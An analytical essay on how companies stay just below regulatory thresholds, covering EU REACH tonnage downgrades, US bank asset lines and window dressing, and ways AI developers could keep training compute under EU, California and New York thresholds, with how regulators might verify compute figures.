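Managers know where the thresholds are and decide how much to make or lend, which comparisons of size with danger ignore when they treat a company's tonnage or a bank's assets as fixed. Most ways of staying under a threshold are lawful. Whether they leave a danger unexamined depends largely on whether the firm really makes or lends less, or only changes what regulators count.

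### Downgrading after a demand for tests

When ECHA checks a registration dossier for gaps, it first sends the company a draft decision that lists the missing studies. The company has 30 days to comment, the EU's member states may propose changes, and ECHA then adopts a final, binding decision. In the three cases described below, the process took four to ten months. During that time the company can still move its registration to a lower tonnage band, where the law may not require the studies.

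A company just above a tonnage threshold can save money by producing less. Suppose it makes 120 tonnes of a substance a year at a profit of €1,000 a tonne, and the draft lists €400,000 worth of studies that apply only from 100 tonnes. If the company cuts production to 99 tonnes, it gives up €21,000 a year, and it would take about 19 years to lose as much as the studies cost.

ECHA closed this route in January 2015, when it announced that it would shorten the process by ignoring any change to a dossier made after the draft decision, according to its Board of Appeal. The Board is part of the agency but rules independently on companies' appeals against ECHA's decisions. A 2019 press release, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, applied the policy to volumes. Companies could not "retrospectively downgrade their tonnage band" to escape a request, because a dossier had to meet the requirements for the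 band that applied when the evaluation opened.

### The 2021 decision

The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021), on joined cases A-006-2020 and A-007-2020, describes a challenge to that policy by two companies in the BASF group. They were the only registrants of a zinc compound, each in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. ECHA sent its draft on 27 June 2019, and 12 days later both companies moved to the band from 10 to 100 tonnes. ECHA recorded the change the next day but refused to consider it in the check. In April 2020 it demanded the studies required from 100 tonnes, including a test for genetic damage in live animals and long-term tests on fish and water fleas.

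The companies said they had chosen the higher band because of an optimistic business forecast. Production had been "far below 1000 t/y", they expected no increase, and they planned to stop making the substance in 2020. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because a company that makes 300 tonnes is also far below 1,000 and belongs in the band the companies were leaving.

The Board of Appeal still ruled for them in November 2021. It found that nothing in REACH forbids ECHA from considering a late downgrade. ECHA itself accepted downgrades between the start of a check and the draft decision, so the cut-off was its own administrative choice. Such a cut-off may be reasonable, but ECHA must still consider important new information that arrives after it. A change of tonnage band is important because the band determines which studies the law requires.

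ECHA also argued that the companies had been bound by the higher tonnage band for years and should have updated their dossiers earlier. The Board answered that a compliance check is meant to find gaps in the dossier at the time of the final decision, not to establish whether a company broke the rules in the past. As a result, a company that owed a study for years may never have to produce it if its tonnage falls into a lower band before ECHA's final decision.

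The Board ruled that ECHA may disregard a downgrade only if it is an abuse of procedure, meaning that the draft decision prompted it and it has no objective industrial or commercial basis. ECHA has to examine each case and may compare the downgrade with past production. It had not done so here, so the Board cancelled the demand for the higher-band studies and sent the case back. The Board did not decide whether the two downgrades were genuine.

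Two animal-welfare groups, Cruelty Free Europe and a science consortium linked to PETA, joined the case on the companies' side. The Board agreed with them that ignoring a genuine downgrade could lead to needless animal tests, when EU law permits animal testing only as a last resort. If the companies really made less than 100 tonnes, the law did not require those studies. If they made more, the downgrade would mean that nobody did the studies, since the substance had no other registrant.

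### Proof of volume, and the 2024 ruling

In July 2022, ECHA changed its practice to consider downgrades until it had sent the company the final decision, according to *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022). A company that downgraded after the draft decision had to show how much it had made or imported in the previous calendar year.

ECHA's test for downgrades was simple, and it failed in a case about 1,6-dichlorohexane. BASF had registered the substance at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year in 2013. ECHA sent a draft decision in January 2022, and in May BASF moved its registration to a lower tonnage band without having commented on the draft. When ECHA asked for proof, BASF reported its 2021 volume, which was still above 100 tonnes. It explained that more than 100 tonnes a year had always gone to one outside customer, which used the substance as a building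 block for polymers and had just announced that it would need less. ECHA disregarded the downgrade because of the 2021 figure.

In the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024), the Board found that one year's volume was not enough. The agency (ECHA) had ignored production in 2022, the year of the change, and had not examined the explanation about the customer. The Board also ruled that ECHA, not the company, bears the burden of proving whether a downgrade is an abuse.

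ECHA had warned that companies can present almost any reason for a downgrade as a commercial one. The warning is partly justified, since avoiding €400,000 of tests is itself a commercial reason. The one-year rule was quick to apply and hard to evade, but it penalised a company that lost a big customer in March. Under the Board's approach that company gets a fair hearing, but ECHA has to investigate the motives of every company that downgrades at a convenient moment, using evidence that the company mostly controls.

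This case mattered less for safety than the zinc case, because ECHA had asked a second registrant of 1,6-dichlorohexane for the same higher-band studies. The Board's ruling concerned who pays for them. ECHA pointed out that a downgrade can change what a company owes the registrants that remain in the higher band.

The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2024) describes a third case, in which the German company LANXESS moved its registration of 1,2-dichlorobenzene from the top band, above 1,000 tonnes, to the band below. LANXESS told ECHA that its production had been falling continuously. ECHA still demanded the larger study of reproduction and offspring that applies from 1,000 tonnes, because LANXESS had been above that line the previous year.

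| Substance | Draft decision | Downgrade | Days between | Change of band (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc compound (two BASF companies) | 27 June 2019 | 9 July 2019 | 12 | 100–1,000 to 10–100 |
| 1,6-dichlorohexane (BASF) | 13 January 2022 | 18 May 2022 | 125 | 100–1,000 to 10–100 |
| 1,2-dichlorobenzene (LANXESS) | 21 June 2023 | 27 July 2023 | 36 | Over 1,000 to 100–1,000 |

Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025), which the European chemical industry's association wrote for its members, reports that the Board held that past exposure at higher volumes does not justify demanding the studies required for a higher tonnage band. This is a problem for persistent chemicals, because tonnes released in earlier years can remain in the environment after a company moves to a lower band.

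The same guide shows that downgrading has become ordinary practice. It advises companies to check whether ECHA is evaluating their substance. If it is, the guide suggests downgrading when they made less than their registered band in the past year. It also advises them to keep customer orders and production plans as evidence. All of this is lawful. The guide notes that the EU sets no deadline for reporting a fall to a lower band, whereas a company that rises into a higher one normally has three months to update. A company can therefore stay registered above its real volume for years, which leaves it room to grow, and correct the figure when ECHA asks for tests.

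A company loses more by leaving the market than by downgrading to a lower tonnage band. If it stops making a substance between the draft and final decisions, it does not have to provide the studies, but it loses its registration and must pay for a new one if it returns. If it stops after the final decision, it keeps its registration but must still provide the studies. A company that downgrades before the final decision keeps a valid registration and can go on selling.

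Three appeals are too few to show how common the practice is, and all of these companies may have had honest reasons. But the appeals do show a weakness in timing, because ECHA announces a demand months before it becomes binding, and tonnage is one of the few facts in a dossier that a company can change in the meantime.

### Splitting imports below one tonne

Companies that import less than one tonne of a chemical a year do not have to register it, so a buyer who needs 4.5 tonnes could in principle have five companies import 900 kilograms each. Whether that works depends on whom the law treats as the importer, a question the EU's Court of Justice addressed in 2024 in a case about Triferto, a Belgian fertiliser wholesaler.

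According to Kokott (2023), *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, a legal adviser's opinion for the court, Triferto bought about 5,900 tonnes of urea in 2019 from Dreymoor, a seller in Singapore. The German distributor Belor, which had already registered the substance as importer, brought the urea into a customs warehouse in Ghent. The Belgian authorities held that Triferto, as the buyer, should have registered it. They fined the company, according to Altius' *REACH obligation to register imported chemicals may be assumed by a person* (2025).

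The Court of Justice sided with the companies, ruling that someone other than the buyer may take on the importer's role if they are established in the EU and have registered the substance. According to the law firm Altius, companies also may not use this freedom to get around REACH, for example by splitting quantities to stay under one tonne.

Triferto wasn't hiding anything. Belor had registered the urea, and Kokott notes that the substance has no particular known hazards and that the EU makes or imports more than ten million tonnes of it a year. After the ruling, the buyer with five importers of 900 kilograms each would have a weak claim to exemption if the arrangement existed only to avoid registration, but five unrelated companies that each want 900 kilograms for their own customers are still exempt. The ruling leaves open what happens at the higher tonnage thresholds, where a group may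 have ordinary business reasons for importing through two subsidiaries and also avoid the 28-day study by doing so.

### Imports with no registration at all

Some companies are above the line but don't register. In 2024, inspectors in 29 European countries carried out 2,603 checks on imports, according to ECHA's *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (2025). *EU gemensamt projekt om Reach och import (REF-12)* (Hedlund, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Swedish Chemicals Agency, reports that 803 of the 1,211 checks on registration concerned substances that someone had to register. In 146 of those 803 checks (18%), nobody had registered the substance.

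| Type or origin of import | Share without a registration |
|---|---|
| Substance on its own | 7% |
| Substance in a mixture | 32% |
| From Turkey | 48% (38 of 80) |
| From the United Kingdom | 28% (25 of 89) |
| From India | 19% (10 of 54) |
| From China | 16% (47 of 299) |
| From the United States | 7% (4 of 61) |

The gap between pure substances and mixtures is consistent with how tonnage is counted under REACH. An importer of varnish has to work out the tonnage of every ingredient, while an importer of a pure solvent has only one substance to count. ECHA thinks the high figure is probably due to importers not knowing the EU's registration rules. Britain's rate may also be high because its manufacturers fell outside the EU's system in 2021, so their EU customers now need a registration of their own or a representative who holds one.

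None of these figures measures avoidance. ECHA said in a podcast about the project that inspectors checked substances imported in amounts above one tonne, where registration is compulsory, so an importer that deliberately kept to 900 kilograms would not appear among the 146. Selling an unregistered substance above one tonne is illegal, and it leaves less known about the substance than a downgrade does, because a downgraded substance still has a dossier with the tests for its lower band.

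Inspectors chose shipments where they expected to find violations, so 18% is not the rate for all EU imports. Similar projects found 6.5% of substances unregistered in 2019 and 3% in 2014, but those projects also covered European manufacturers, so the figures don't prove that compliance has got worse. When inspectors found a violation before the goods had cleared customs, the authorities almost always stopped the goods or released them only after the importer had corrected the violation, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

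### Banks just under $10 billion and $50 billion

Bank assets are harder to hide than tonnes of a chemical in a varnish, because every bank reports them each quarter. These reports also make banks good subjects for studying behaviour near a threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two thresholds that mattered to mid-sized banks, at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, and researchers can compare how banks behaved before and after the Act.

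One cost of reaching $10 billion in assets is lower income from debit card fees. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. The Act led to a cap on that fee for banks with $10 billion or more. The cap cut their average fee from about 44 cents to about 24 cents from 2011. A bank whose customers make 100 million debit payments a year therefore lost about $20 million a year by crossing the line. If it earns 1% on its assets, it needs another $2 billion in assets to make up the loss.

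Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, compared banks approaching either line with other banks, before and after the Act. They needed both periods because banks of $9 billion might always grow more slowly than banks of $3 billion. After the Act, banks just below the lines increased their assets and loans more slowly than the comparison predicted. They also charged higher interest on loans, so their borrowers paid part of the cost of staying below the lines.

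In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used such behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. If the rules cost nothing, the number of banks of each size should change smoothly between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. If they are expensive, banks will bunch just below $10 billion, and the size of the distortion shows how much profit they are willing to give up to avoid the rules.

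A hypothetical bank could grow to $10.6 billion in assets but stops at $9.9 billion. If it earns 1% a year on assets, it gives up $7 million a year, so avoiding the duties must be worth at least that much to it. If another bank grows to $11.5 billion, the duties must cost it less than the $16 million a year it would lose by stopping at $9.9 billion. For a bank that finds both choices equally good, the cost of the duties equals the profit it would give up by stopping.

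The researchers found that the costs of the Dodd-Frank Act were substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates. This gap would be expected if banks that lobby against a rule report every related expense, including some they would have had anyway. But the researchers' method also underestimates the costs, because some banks can't easily stop growing while customers keep bringing deposits, so they cross the line even when the duties are expensive. The estimate also leaves out the higher interest that borrowers pay.

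Banks can lawfully slow their growth to stay under a threshold. At $10 billion in assets, this does little harm to financial stability because a failure at that size rarely threatens other banks. The main loss is oversight by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Banks that the threshold doesn't slow are more worrying. If a bank's growth is very profitable, the cost of crossing is small compared with what it earns by expanding. Silicon Valley Bank passed $50 billion and $100 billion within a few years without pausing, so a threshold may hold back cautious banks more than reckless ones.

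### Jumping the gap

A bank that has to cross the $10 billion line can try to do so quickly by buying another bank. Suppose the duties and lost card fees above the line cost $30 million a year. A bank that earns 1% on its assets before those costs would then earn less at any size between $10 billion and $13 billion than it did just under the line. Growing by 8% a year from $9.9 billion, it would spend between three and four years in that range. If it bought a bank with $4 billion in assets, it would reach $13.9 billion the day the deal closed.

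In *Regulatory Asset Thresholds and Acquisition Activity in the Banking Industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022) tested whether banks reason this way. They compared banks approaching $10 billion in assets with banks further away, before and after the Act, and found that the approaching banks became more likely to buy others. This complements the finding of slower growth, since ordinary expansion became less attractive near the line and a large purchase became more attractive.

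The same thing happened at the $50 billion line. In 2014 the lender CIT, which had about $44 billion in assets, agreed to buy OneWest, which had about $23 billion. The deal would take CIT to about $67 billion in one step.

Bank mergers are also lawful, and regulators have to approve them. A merger puts a bank under the stricter rules sooner, as legislators wanted. But it also creates a larger bank, which has to combine two sets of computer systems and loan files just as the new duties begin. The threshold can therefore increase the danger from bank size that legislators meant it to contain.

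### Shrinking for one day

The largest banks can reduce the balance-sheet figures they report for a given date, a practice called window dressing, though they can't get under a line by growing slowly. The G-SIB score determines how much extra capital they must hold, and most of its indicators come from the balance sheet on 31 December.

A hypothetical US bank has $600 billion of risk-weighted assets and a method 2 score of 231, so its surcharge is 1.5%. With a score under 230, the surcharge would be 1% and the bank would need $3 billion less capital. The bank holds $10 trillion of privately traded derivatives, counted by face value, and method 2 gives about 1.55 points for each trillion. If it cuts them by $1.5 trillion before the end of December, its score falls by 2.3 points and rounds to 229, which lowers its capital requirement by $3 billion for a year.

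Much of a $1.5 trillion cut in derivatives can be bookkeeping. If a bank has agreed to pay one dealer a fixed rate on $1 billion and to receive the same rate on $1 billion from another, the two contracts roughly offset each other, and the three firms can agree to cancel them. The face value falls by $2 billion while the bank's exposure to interest rates stays the same. Some of that reduction is a real improvement, since fewer contracts mean fewer claims to untangle if a firm fails. Cuts in lending, by contrast, can be temporary, as when a bank that lends overnight against government bonds lets the loans run out on 30 December and makes them again on 2 January.

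Three Federal Reserve economists, Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, found in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (2020) that American G-SIBs reduced their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by cutting the face value of their derivatives. Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues (2022) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that systemically important European banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, which lowered their capital requirements.

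A fall in December could be seasonal, because many customers do less business then. But the European study found larger reductions at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. A seasonal slowdown would not produce that pattern.

Window dressing is lawful as long as the figures for the day are true, but it leaves a hazard partly unchecked. The invented bank holds capital for a score of 229 all year, although it scores 231 or more on an ordinary day. Because the score partly compares banks with one another, the practice also makes banks that don't adjust their figures look more important than they are. When several large lenders withdraw from short-term lending in the same week, investment funds and smaller banks find it harder to borrow. Regulators have proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year.

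Smaller banks can also reduce their assets temporarily to stay below $10 billion. The cap on debit-card fees depends on a bank's assets on 31 December, so a bank with $10.3 billion in September can sell bonds to repay some borrowing and end the year at $9.9 billion. Consumer supervision is harder to avoid this way because it depends on a bank's assets over four consecutive quarters.

### New York Community Bank

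New York Community Bancorp used almost all of the methods described above. It lent mainly to owners of New York City apartment buildings, many of them rent-regulated, and for years it stayed just under the $50 billion line, partly by selling loans to other lenders. Its assets at the end of each year from 2014 to 2017 were $48.6 billion, $50.3 billion, $48.9 billion and $49.1 billion. The 2015 figure did not trigger the stricter rules, because those depended on the average over four quarters.

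In 2015 New York Community Bancorp tried to pass the $50 billion threshold through an acquisition. It agreed to buy Astoria Financial, which would have raised its assets to about $64 billion, but the two companies abandoned the deal at the end of 2016 after failing to get regulatory approval in time. Congress raised the threshold in 2018, and the bank grew past $50 billion within the year.

It then crossed the next line quickly. In December 2022 it bought Flagstar, a Michigan lender, which brought its assets to about $90 billion. In March 2023 it bought much of the failed Signature Bank from the FDIC and ended the month with about $124 billion, twice its size 15 months earlier. The price looked excellent, and the bank recorded a gain of about $2 billion because the assets were worth more than it had paid.

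On 31 January 2024 the bank announced a loss of about $250 million for the last quarter of 2023. It set aside $552 million for bad loans, up from $62 million the quarter before, and cut its quarterly dividend from 17 cents a share to 5. It explained that it was now in the category of banks with more than $100 billion in assets and had to build up capital and liquid assets faster than planned. The share price fell by 38% that day. A month later the bank disclosed serious weaknesses in how it reviewed its loans, replaced its chief executive and wrote down $2.4 billion of the value it had recorded for past acquisitions. In March it had to raise about $1 billion from investors led by the former Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin.

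Only part of this was a cost of crossing the line. The bank would have had to face its bad loans at $90 billion too, because a 2019 New York law that limited rent increases had made many of the buildings securing its loans less valuable. The dividend cut is closer to a cost of the threshold. With about 722 million shares, it kept roughly $350 million a year inside the bank, though shareholders still owned that money and the bank was safer for it. The new category mostly affected the timing, by forcing the bank to deal in one quarter with problems that it might have spread over several years.

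That suggests the lighter rules had let a hazard build up. While the bank stayed under $50 billion in assets, it did not take part in the Federal Reserve's yearly stress tests, although its loans were concentrated in one kind of building in one city. Nobody can say whether the Federal Reserve would have anticipated the rent law in such a test. But when a bank sells loans to stay at $49 billion, its supervisors can see that it finds the next level of scrutiny expensive, and they could treat that as a reason to look more closely.

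The bank, which renamed itself Flagstar Financial in 2024, then went back below the line. It sold its business of financing other mortgage lenders to JPMorgan Chase and reduced its lending on apartment buildings, and its assets fell from about $100 billion at the end of 2024 to about $92 billion by the middle of 2025. The Federal Reserve requires four straight quarters below the line, so the bank could leave the category for banks above $100 billion no earlier than the end of 2025. In October 2025 it merged its holding company into the bank itself. As with Signature, this puts it outside the Federal Reserve's categories at any size, although the OCC, the national bank regulator, still supervises it.

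## How AI developers can stay below a compute line

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any AI developer has kept a training run below a compute threshold to avoid duties, although economists have found banks bunching under $10 billion in assets. The literature on AI consists of warnings. Cohere predicted that thresholds would give developers a reason to game them, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses hypothetical companies to describe techniques that developers could use to do so.

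This is weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and its power to fine began a year later, while California's law dates from January 2026. There are also too few models to test for bunching just below the line. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and many developers publish no compute figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, which might be enough.

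A developer's motive for staying below a line is even harder to establish. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even without regulation. GPT-5 used less compute for commercial reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro looks more suspicious, since Epoch AI's estimate puts it just below the EU's 10^25 line. But the estimate is uncertain, and US export controls give Chinese developers a separate reason to economise on chips. Only something like an internal planning document would settle the question.

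The incentive to stay below the line probably matters most to small developers near it. Suppose the duties cost $3 million and a developer would have to halve a planned run of 2 × 10^25 operations to avoid them. Halving the run makes financial sense if the weaker model would earn $1 million less, but not if it would earn $20 million less.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. That comparison overstates the benefit of distillation, because a small model trained in the ordinary way would also have kept much of the ability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments with a fairer comparison, in which the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models that performed equally well. They estimate that reusing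 models could reduce compute by up to tenfold.

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations, spends 10^24 generating private outputs from it, and trains a student on them with 7 × 10^24. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the teacher's own training doesn't count toward the student's total, so that total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the line.

The rules are less clear when one company makes both the teacher and the student. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that smaller variants keep the general-purpose status of the model they came from. The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation when explaining why. Yet it excludes the teacher's training from the compute count even if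 the teacher and student are the same model. A rival that distils another company's model has a stronger case for excluding the teacher's training. In both situations, the Commission could still designate a student that matches the most advanced models.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has no such backstop. It counts compute from the original training run and later modifications, and does not mention distillation. The New York law signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At the 2024 rental price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million would have bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the state's main threshold. Legislators removed the clause in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier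 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the duties to any student model whose teacher model is above the line. This works if the developer knows which teacher it trained on, but many developers also train on model outputs from the web without knowing which models wrote them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, argues that models built on one another's outputs already strain the AI Act's assumptions about who makes what.

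### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on text written by other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case. Microsoft used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write the text.

The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not public data, so a developer can lower its total by publishing the data. Suppose a main run takes 8 × 10^24 operations, generating private data takes 2 × 10^24 and fine-tuning takes 5 × 10^23. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the line. Publishing the data lowers the total to 8.5 × 10^24 without changing the model. It also gives rivals the data, though outsiders can then inspect it.

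The compute used to generate private data is also hard to count. A developer may generate one dataset for several models, or buy text from a company that doesn't disclose how much compute each answer takes. Models can create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as Moonshot AI's models did for Kimi K2. The compute used to create these environments is harder to trace than the compute used to generate a page of text.

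President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, left out synthetic data. California's legislature did not mention synthetic data, so a court might have to decide whether generating it counts as part of the "original training run". New York copied California's wording.

### Building on an existing model

A company can also start from someone else's model. In the EU, it becomes a provider only if it adds more than about a third of the original model's compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the April 2025 draft of the guidelines also covered anyone whose modification brought the combined total above 10^25. The final guidelines dropped that test, so a company can take a model from just below the line to above it without becoming a provider, if it adds no more than about a third of the original compute.

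The fraction also allows a lot of modification when the original model is very large. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could use almost 10^26 more to modify it, nearly ten times the EU's line, without becoming a provider. Under the draft, the company would have become a provider at about 3 × 10^24.

How much capability a developer gains from a third more compute depends on the kind of training. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Under that law, 14.4% more compute cuts the loss by 2%, the smallest gain they consider statistically reliable, and a third more cuts it by about 4%. They therefore propose counting fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute. This calculation doesn't hold for reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 probably took far less than a third more compute than GPT-4o,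 yet gained about ten times what a third more ordinary pre-training would add. The one-third rule would not have helped OpenAI, which was working on its own model, but another company could apply the same technique to an open-weight model.

California's wording leaves a similar gap, because a company is a frontier developer only if it used the 10^26 operations itself. If one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer.

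| Compute spent on | EU, 10^25 line | California and New York, 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| Training a distillation teacher | Doesn't count toward the student | Not mentioned |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
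| Another company's original model | Doesn't count if the modification takes less than a third | Each company's own compute decides whether it is a frontier developer |

A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more compute for each answer it produces. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds attaches duties to compute used after training. The approach is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but an attacker may need only a few good answers.

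### Avoiding the duties by legal means

A developer can avoid a provider's duties by restricting who may use its model, without changing the model itself. The Commission says that a developer outside the EU is not the provider if it has clearly excluded the EU market, including for products that others build on the model. Whoever then puts such a product on the EU market becomes the provider and takes on the duties, but may know little about how the model was trained.

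Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 come close to such an exclusion. Meta does not license the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it lets them use products that contain the models. A company in Texas can therefore build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in France, so Meta has probably not excluded the EU market in the Commission's sense.

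The pattern also suggests that compute was not the reason for the restriction. It covered a Llama 3.2 model with only 11 billion parameters, far too small to approach the threshold, while Meta licensed the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in the EU even though it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In 2024 Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but refusing does not exempt it from the Act.

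Keeping a model inside the company is a better way to avoid regulatory duties in Europe than in California. The AI Act mostly applies once a provider puts a model on the market, though it also covers some internal use. A model used only to train another model for sale is a borderline case. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model it had announced but not released. California's duties also cover models that a large developer uses only internally.

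Under California's revenue test, a start-up that raised $2 billion from investors but earned $50 million last year can train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without having to publish a risk framework. New York's original law would have covered it, because it defined large developers by spending of more than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley. Moving the work to a subsidiary doesn't help, since California adds up the revenue of affiliates. But an investor that lacks control is not an affiliate, and the statute does not define control. The affiliate rule also doesn't apply to compute. If one subsidiary does 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and its sister company does 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, each could argue that it never used 10^26, though a court might well reject that. The EU guidelines count work done on the provider's behalf.

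The EU's rebuttal procedure can exempt a developer whose inefficient, unremarkable model has crossed the compute line, which gives the developer less reason to hide that it crossed. The developer can choose which benchmark scores to present, but the Commission can withdraw an exemption that rested on incomplete or misleading information.

### Checking a developer's figure

REACH inspectors can check a company's declared tonnage against customs records, but a regulator that doubts a developer's compute figure has to reconstruct a training run that may have finished months earlier.

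A regulator can start with the developer's own records. The AI Act requires providers to document the compute used in training. The Commission can demand this information and, Stan reports, fine a provider simply for refusing. However, providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt from keeping the technical documentation. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which Epoch AI puts at about half the threshold, are open-weight models, so the exemption may apply where a regulator most needs the records. In California, a developer doesn't have to report its compute even when it releases a frontier model.

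Regulators can check a developer's reported compute against its chip records. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 operations, and its cloud bill shows 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At full speed the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so they would have run at 31% of their peak, which is plausible. If the bill shows 60 days, the figure falls to 16%, and the regulator should ask what else the chips were doing. There may be an innocent explanation, since failed experiments and safety tests don't count toward the reported total. A regulator can use bills to set an upper limit on the total, but not to tell which operations belonged to the model.

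Under the 2023 executive order, cloud companies had to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Such a cluster has about 100,000 H100s. At half speed, it could reach 10^25 operations in just over two days. A developer with a tenth as many chips could do the same in just over three weeks without its cloud provider having to report the cluster. A developer can also split the work between cloud companies or own the chips itself.

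Some proposals for international agreements would limit computing speed as well as total operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Three of them would regulate clusters above a set size, which ranges from 16 H100s to the equivalent of about 1,000. An inspector could check such a limit by counting chips, without working out what they had computed.

Outsiders' estimates are useful mainly for deciding whom to investigate. They are too imprecise to settle whether a model used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Employees know much more. California protects them from retaliation if they report violations, while New York removed its protections for AI workers when it amended its law.

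Clearer rules on which compute to count would leave less to investigate. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that ambiguity creates loopholes. They also want to avoid discouraging work that makes models safer, which is a good reason for the EU to leave safety tests out of the compute total.

### What a smaller run costs

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a developer that stays below the line gets a weaker model, which needs less oversight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) bases this argument on the claim that performance corresponds to training compute.

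A frontier developer whose methods are already as good as anyone's would have to give up capability to train with less compute. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues derived from Meta's Llama models, cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 operations would lower capability by about 0.66 units, over 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. No leading company would accept that loss to avoid some testing and paperwork. Epoch AI likewise expects new capabilities to keep appearing first at the developers that spend the most on compute.

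The reply is weaker for training runs just above the line. Halving a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP lowers capability by about 0.12 units, which shortens the tasks the model can complete by roughly a third. Reasoning training could more than make up for that. Waiting would also help, because if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it halves in under five months.

A compute line fails when a model can learn from a stronger one through distillation. Most of the compute behind the student model's capability went into training the teacher, so the student's own training compute no longer shows how much it can do. A distilled model usually doesn't surpass its teacher, so distillation is unlikely to produce the first model with a new dangerous ability. But it can produce a later model with the same ability that falls below the line and may be free to download.

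## How chemical and bank thresholds were revised

The European Union set the lowest REACH threshold at one tonne in 2006, and Congress set the main American bank threshold at $50 billion in 2010. Congress has since raised its threshold to $250 billion, and bank regulators want to raise several others. The EU has not changed its threshold, although REACH requires reviews of the duties attached to it and the European Commission promised in 2020 to rewrite those duties.

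### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress gave little explanation for the figure. From 2014, Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on regulation after the crisis, suggested raising it to about $100 billion for some of the requirements. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also came to favour a higher threshold.

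The Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for a few duties, such as resolution plans, but only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommended it, and the council never did. Raising it for the other duties required a new law.

Mid-sized banks argued that they were simple lenders and that compliance took money away from their customers. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), told a Senate committee in 2015 that banks like SVB did not pose systemic risks. SVB had about $40 billion in assets at the time and expected to cross the threshold.

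Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act in May 2018, with votes from both parties. The act immediately freed banks with less than $100 billion in assets from most of the stricter standards. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion were to be freed 18 months later, except from any standards the Federal Reserve chose to keep.

Opponents said the bill would release 25 of the 38 largest banks, with about $3.5 trillion in combined assets, from stricter oversight. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would slightly raise the chance of a failure among banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion. It put the total cost to the federal budget at $671 million over ten years.

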